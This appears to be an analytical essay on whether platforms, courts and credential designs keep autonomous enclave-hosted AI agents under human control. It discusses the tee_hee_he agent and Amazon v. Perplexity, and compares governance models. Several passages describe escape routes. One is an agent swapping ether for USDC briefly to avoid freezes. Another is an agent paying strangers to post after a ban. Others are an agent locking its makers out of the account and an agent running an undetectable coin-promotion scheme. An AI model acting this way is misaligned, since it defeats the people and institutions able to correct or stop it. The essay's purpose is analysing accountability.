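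The agent could hold only ether and still buy things priced in stablecoins by swapping ether for USDC just before each payment. It could hold the USDC for less than a minute, which would give Circle little chance to freeze it. Coinbase's x402 standard lets programs make small payments for data, computing and access to other companies' software. The Block's *Coinbase for Agents sets up dedicated accounts for AI bots* reports that over 10,000 online merchants have adopted x402. In principle an agent can pay these merchants from its own address without an identity check.

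The agent can't use its ether to pay a seller who accepts only bank cards or bank transfers. Someone would first have to convert the ether into dollars in a bank account, and both the exchange and the bank will ask that person for identification. This probably rules out paying many of the large cloud companies directly, including for the enclave hardware that the agent runs on. The same problem applies to taxes and most lawyers' bills.

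Some smaller hosting companies and resellers accept cryptocurrency, but they usually offer less choice of hardware. Otherwise, the agent can send ether to a person who pays the bill with their own card. That person has already passed a bank's identity check, and the agent's server stays on only as long as they keep paying.

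## Whether platform power amounts to human control of the agent

Whoever pays an agent's hosting bill can stop it by not paying, and X can silence it by closing its account. Someone who finds enclave agents alarming might take comfort from such powers and argue as follows:

1. An enclave agent affects the world mainly through platforms.
2. Platforms can cut it off.
3. People decide when platforms do so.
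4. Therefore people still control the agent.

Each premise is partly true, but together they support only the weaker conclusion that some people could stop much of what the agent does if they knew they had a reason to.

### What a ban can't reach

A ban works well against an agent that does nothing but post. X could have ended tee_hee_he's public posting with one change to its database. But the agent also had a wallet, and no company can freeze ether controlled by a private key on Ethereum. An agent that had lost all its accounts could still pay a stranger in ether to post for it, if it still had a way to find one.

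A ban also comes after the agent has acted. People bought the $TEE token within hours of tee_hee_he's announcement, so a suspension on the second day wouldn't have undone their purchases.

### Stopping an agent and steering it

X had a veto over tee_hee_he, since it could have stopped the program from posting, but it couldn't direct the program to write a given sentence. Similarly, a medical board can take away a surgeon's licence but can't make the surgeon perform a particular operation.

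X could have written the sentence itself and published it from the agent's account. That would have given X control of the account but not of the agent, which would have kept running as before and might have posted something contradictory half an hour later. Nous Research wrote that an AI without an attestation of exclusive ownership is "just a sophisticated puppet". X's power to shut the account doesn't make the agent a puppet in that sense, because X doesn't control what the agent does.

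X can exert some direction over an agent by using its veto selectively. The tee_hee_he agent wrote 48 posts a day. If X had hidden all but the dozen it liked best each day, readers would have seen a different character from the one the program was producing. An agent that learned from its view counts might also shift towards what X preferred. X could also threaten to suspend an agent unless it dropped a subject. Threats work on people because they read the warning and want to keep the account, but a program does neither unless someone designed it to.

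OpenRouter was better placed than X to direct tee_hee_he, because it could have changed the language model's text before the program received it. That would have fully counted as human control, and followers could not have noticed it. Running an open model inside the enclave prevents this, if the hardware is large enough for the model.

### Who decides, and what they know

Often no person decides to suspend an account. X's spam filters and Meta's AI moderation can do it automatically, sometimes by mistake. People built these systems and can reverse the suspensions, but if a filter suspends an agent for posting on a schedule, no person has judged whether the agent was doing harm.

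Platform staff who can intervene also need to know when they should. Suppose an agent uses an address it has never published to buy a little-known cryptocurrency, praises the coin on X for a week, and then sells. X can see the posts and anyone can see the trades on the ledger, but nothing connects the trades to the posts. The enclave keeps the agent's memory private, so X can't check it for a motive. X's staff could stop the scheme at the first post, but they have no more reason to act against the agent than against anyone else who praises a coin.

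It also matters who holds the power. The makers of tee_hee_he wanted to prove that no human was directing the agent after setting it up. X's powers are compatible with that, since nobody at X was writing the posts, but they refute the stronger claim that the agent was independent of all humans, which the makers' phrase "fully-autonomous" suggests. An investor who fears that the deployer will suddenly sell everything cares about independence from the deployer, so X's power to suspend an account makes no difference to them unless the deployer can influence X. That power should somewhat reassure a regulator who fears an agent independent of everyone, which nobody can stop.

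A deployer who has publicly renounced control of an agent might still use the platform to control it secretly. They could ask a friend at X to suspend the agent's account, or report its posts under another name. This adds little to their power, since they can already stop the agent by unplugging the machine, but it hides their involvement because followers would blame X for a suspension, whereas they would blame the makers for an outage. If the friend reset the account's password instead, the deployer could also post as the agent. An attestation of the agent's program would not reveal that the friend had done either.

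If the deployer and the platform belong to the same corporate group, as they would if SpaceXAI launched an enclave agent on X, followers should assume that the deployer has all of the platform's powers.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The law affects how easily a platform can cut an agent off. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, includes an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the assistant takes screenshots of the page on the customer's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions for navigating the site. Amazon sued, and in March 2026 it won a court order that kept the assistant out of Amazon accounts.

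Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, which applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. On 4 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the order. The court was the first federal appeals court to consider how that law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

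The Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and concluded that the customer, rather than Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for using an agent.

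The ruling interprets only the word "access", leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and adds in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. On 10 September the appeals court rejected a further request from Amazon and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

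The August ruling deprived Amazon of one legal argument, but Amazon could still block an agent without asking a judge. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and told Muse's users that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions they had agreed to. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint the next day, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

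Meta says it keeps users' passwords in secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them, so in this respect Muse resembles an enclave agent. Amazon still complained that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials, and that it didn't identify itself while browsing. Proof that nobody can read a password won't satisfy a platform that objects to the agent having it at all.

The ruling would probably help an enclave agent less than it helped Perplexity. Comet runs on the customer's own computer, and according to a brief filed in the case, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. An enclave agent usually runs on a server and contacts X itself. The court also found that Comet's assistant couldn't operate wholly independently, because it needed the user's direction as well as Perplexity's instructions. The tee_hee_he program had no user telling it what to post.

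If a court treated an enclave agent as a tool too, it would probably name the deployer as the person who accesses X, as it would for the contract. The court could then hold the deployer responsible for the agent, but its finding wouldn't show that the deployer controlled the agent.

### The Delegation Rights model

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether a program may act in a user's account. They apply Grossman and Hart's theory of residual control to a user, a company that provides an agent, and a platform, and compare three regimes:

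- Under platform control, the platform may exclude any agent.
- Under user control, the user has a protected right to use one.
- Under certified delegation, the platform must admit an agent that meets a published risk standard and may refuse any other.

Their main objection to platform control is what economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a user and an agent company spend $60 on a shopping tool that works only on Amazon and produces $100 of value there. Once they have spent the money, Amazon can threaten to block the tool unless they give it half of the $100. That would leave them with $50, a loss of $10, so if they foresee the demand they won't build the tool.

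In the model, the user, the agent company and the platform first choose how much to invest. Call these amounts *u*, *a* and *p*. With the numbers in the main simulation, the three together produce

*V* = 10 × *u*^0.2 × *a*^0.3 × *p*^0.25.

If they can't reach a deal with the platform, the user and the agent company can still produce

*v* = 0 under platform control, or

*v* = λ × 10 × *u*^0.2 × *a*^0.3 under user control.

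λ measures how well the agent works without the platform's cooperation, and the simulation sets it at 0.25. The parties share the gains according to the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds to the group across every possible order of joining. An extra dollar of *v* therefore gives the user and the agent company about 17 cents each and costs the platform about 33 cents. Platform control sets *v* to zero, so the user and the company get a smaller return on their investment and invest less.

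User control has a different drawback. An automated account can leak other people's data, overload a server or make fraud harder to detect. The model represents the expected harm as

*K* = 0.15/(1 + 2*a*),

which falls as the agent company invests more. But the company receives only a third of the benefit of reducing this harm, so it does too little. Certified delegation sets a maximum for *K*. An agent that stays within the limit gets the protection of user control, and any other agent remains under platform control.

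In the main simulation, society loses 19.5% of the best achievable welfare under platform control, 17.5% under user control and 9.5% under certified delegation. Zhang and Xu also tried 14 variants of the model. The agent company invested less under platform control than under user control in all 14, and certified delegation gave the best result in 13.

Zhang and Xu chose the simulation's parameters to illustrate the mechanism and stress that the results don't estimate the effects of any real dispute. The simulation gives only modest support to the complaint about platform vetoes, because removing the veto recovers just two percentage points of the loss. Most of the improvement comes from the certification standard, which raises the agent company's investment from 1.08 units to 1.96.

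The benefit of that investment depends partly on a simplification that Zhang and Xu acknowledge. The model treats spending on safety and usefulness as a single quantity, so a stricter safety standard automatically makes the agent better at its job. They also note that the company might need a subsidy or other inducement to invest as much as the best standard requires. The equations give the 9.5% figure only if certification costs nothing.

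The balance also depends on the kind of platform. Zhang and Xu ran one version of the model with numbers meant to suggest online shopping and another with numbers meant to suggest a closed social network, where the platform contributes more of the value and messages contain other people's information. User control did better in the shopping version, but the two regimes were almost equal in the social network version. A public network like X probably lies between them.

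### When the deployer can't revoke access

Zhang and Xu's proposal wouldn't protect an agent like tee_hee_he. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to let a program use the account on the holder's behalf. The holder remains the party to the contract and must be able to revoke the permission. The program may do only what the holder was already entitled to do.

An agent fails the test of revocability if its deployer cannot regain access. During the first week, tee_hee_he's makers could stop the program only by unplugging the machine, which would have left them without the passwords. Zhang and Xu also want the user to confirm any change to security settings separately, but the tee_hee_he program changed those settings to lock its users out. Under certified delegation, such an agent would stay under platform control however safe its code was.

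To meet the revocation requirement without being able to post secretly, a deployer could keep a signing key that the program accepts only for the command "stop". On receiving that command, the program would publish a signed notice that the agent had ended, cancel its access token and release the password. The deployer could then recover the account, but couldn't pass off their own posts as the agent's to anyone who had seen the notice. They would also have to admit that the account had been theirs all along, which conflicts with the claim that the agent owned it.

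### Login checks inside the platform's own enclave

If X ran its login system in an enclave, as Nous Research suggested, it could publish login code that, for example, stops anyone from changing an enclave agent's password without knowing the current one. Followers could then verify both the agent's program and X's login program. Under that rule, X's staff couldn't use the login program to return the account to a deployer who had reported it stolen.

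The guarantee would cover only the parts of X that ran in the enclave. If the server that publishes posts ran outside it, an employee with the right access could add a post without logging in. X could also override the agent's login by installing different login code or switching the enclave off, but anyone who checked the attestation would see that the code had changed.

X has little commercial reason to build accounts without recovery, since most of its users want help getting back in when they lose a password. It could offer such accounts as an option, and perhaps charge for them.

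### Lending access through an enclave

Another design leaves a human as the account's owner. *OAuth3*, a handbook from the Teleport project, starts from the problem the Bobu volunteers faced, that platforms offer only broad permissions. In the proposed system, the user gives their login to a proxy, a go-between program in an enclave, and the proxy grants apps narrower permissions than the platform does.

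In the handbook's example, a user allows one "safe" post a day for a month. The agent sends each draft to the proxy, which checks the date, the number of posts that day and the content before forwarding it to X. Even if the agent malfunctioned completely, it could publish at most 31 posts.

The user can normally overrule the agent by withdrawing the permission, unless they have told the proxy to refuse such a request. The handbook considers an app that locks the user out of their own account. Like tee_hee_he's makers, that user would have a contract in their name but no way to log in.

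X (formerly Twitter) can still cancel access, whoever controls the account. The handbook lists the limits set by platforms' terms of use as an open question, and they may be the approach's biggest practical problem. The early version for Twitter uses an open session and an undocumented interface. X's rules allow automation only through its official interface, so it could suspend the user's account if it noticed.

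### A mandate from a named human

Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, proposes a design that gives the human a more active role. Ganesan designed it mainly for agents that write and publish software, and hasn't yet built a full version. It relies on passkeys, which are login keys that people keep on a phone or computer and use with a fingerprint or a PIN. The design works as follows:

1. Secure hardware creates a separate key for the agent at each service it will use.
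2. A named person uses their passkey to sign a mandate, which lists the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date.
3. The service links the agent's key to that person's account, as a credential it can revoke separately.
4. When the agent acts, the service checks its signature and mandate. For a risky action, such as publishing a software package, it also requires an approval from the person's passkey. Each approval covers one action and can't be reused.

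The person and the service each have a veto. The person can refuse an approval or let the mandate expire, and the service can revoke the agent's credential while leaving the person's account open. The person also partly directs the agent by choosing what the mandate permits, though the agent still picks among the permitted actions. The service makes the final decision on access because it carries out the checks.

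This design gives up exclusive access, but it might preserve what tee_hee_he's followers cared about. The service can distinguish the agent's actions from the person's because each uses a different key. If X adopted the design and labelled posts accordingly, a deployer could keep the account and readers could still see which posts the agent had made. Readers would need an attestation to check that the deployer wasn't supplying the agent's text, and they would have to trust X's labels unless X also published the signatures.

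### A safeguard or an unaccountable power

In all three designs the platform can still refuse to serve the agent, and there are good reasons to want platforms to have this power over enclave agents. Their makers have deliberately given up much of their ability to correct them, and shutting down one machine would not stop an agent that ran on many companies' machines. If the agent began sending threats, X could stop the messages within minutes, whereas a court would first have to find someone to give an order to. Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, accepts that companies need the power to exclude to fend off hostile attacks on their servers.

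Goldman also expects companies to claim more of this power than they should have, and Amazon's complaints about Muse suggest why. Some are about security, such as how Muse handles passwords. Constantin reports that Amazon also objects to agents bypassing the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Amazon says this gives customers worse results, but it presumably also makes it harder for Amazon to influence what they buy.

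The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* reports that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws. The court wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Eliza Labs raised a similar suspicion about X's motives, but its lawsuit ended before a court could assess it.

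Commercial motives can also lead a platform to do nothing. X makes money from attention, so it has some reason to tolerate a popular agent that misleads people. Anyone who counts on platforms to restrain dangerous agents assumes that the companies' interests will match the public's when it matters.

Zhang and Xu try to keep the safeguard while holding platforms accountable for its use. Under their rules, a platform could suspend a certified agent immediately in an emergency, but only for a limited time, and it would have to log its technical reasons and allow an appeal. Where the platform competes with agent companies, they favour certification by independent auditors under public oversight. A platform that certified agents could use safety requirements to raise its rivals' costs, and a government agency might be too slow. They acknowledge that platforms or established agent companies could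 also capture the auditors.

An agent that nobody can revoke wouldn't qualify for certification, but lawmakers could still require platforms to log their reasons for suspending it. X would keep its power to suspend the agent, and an outside reviewer could find out whether a person or a filter had made the decision and whether the deployer had requested it.
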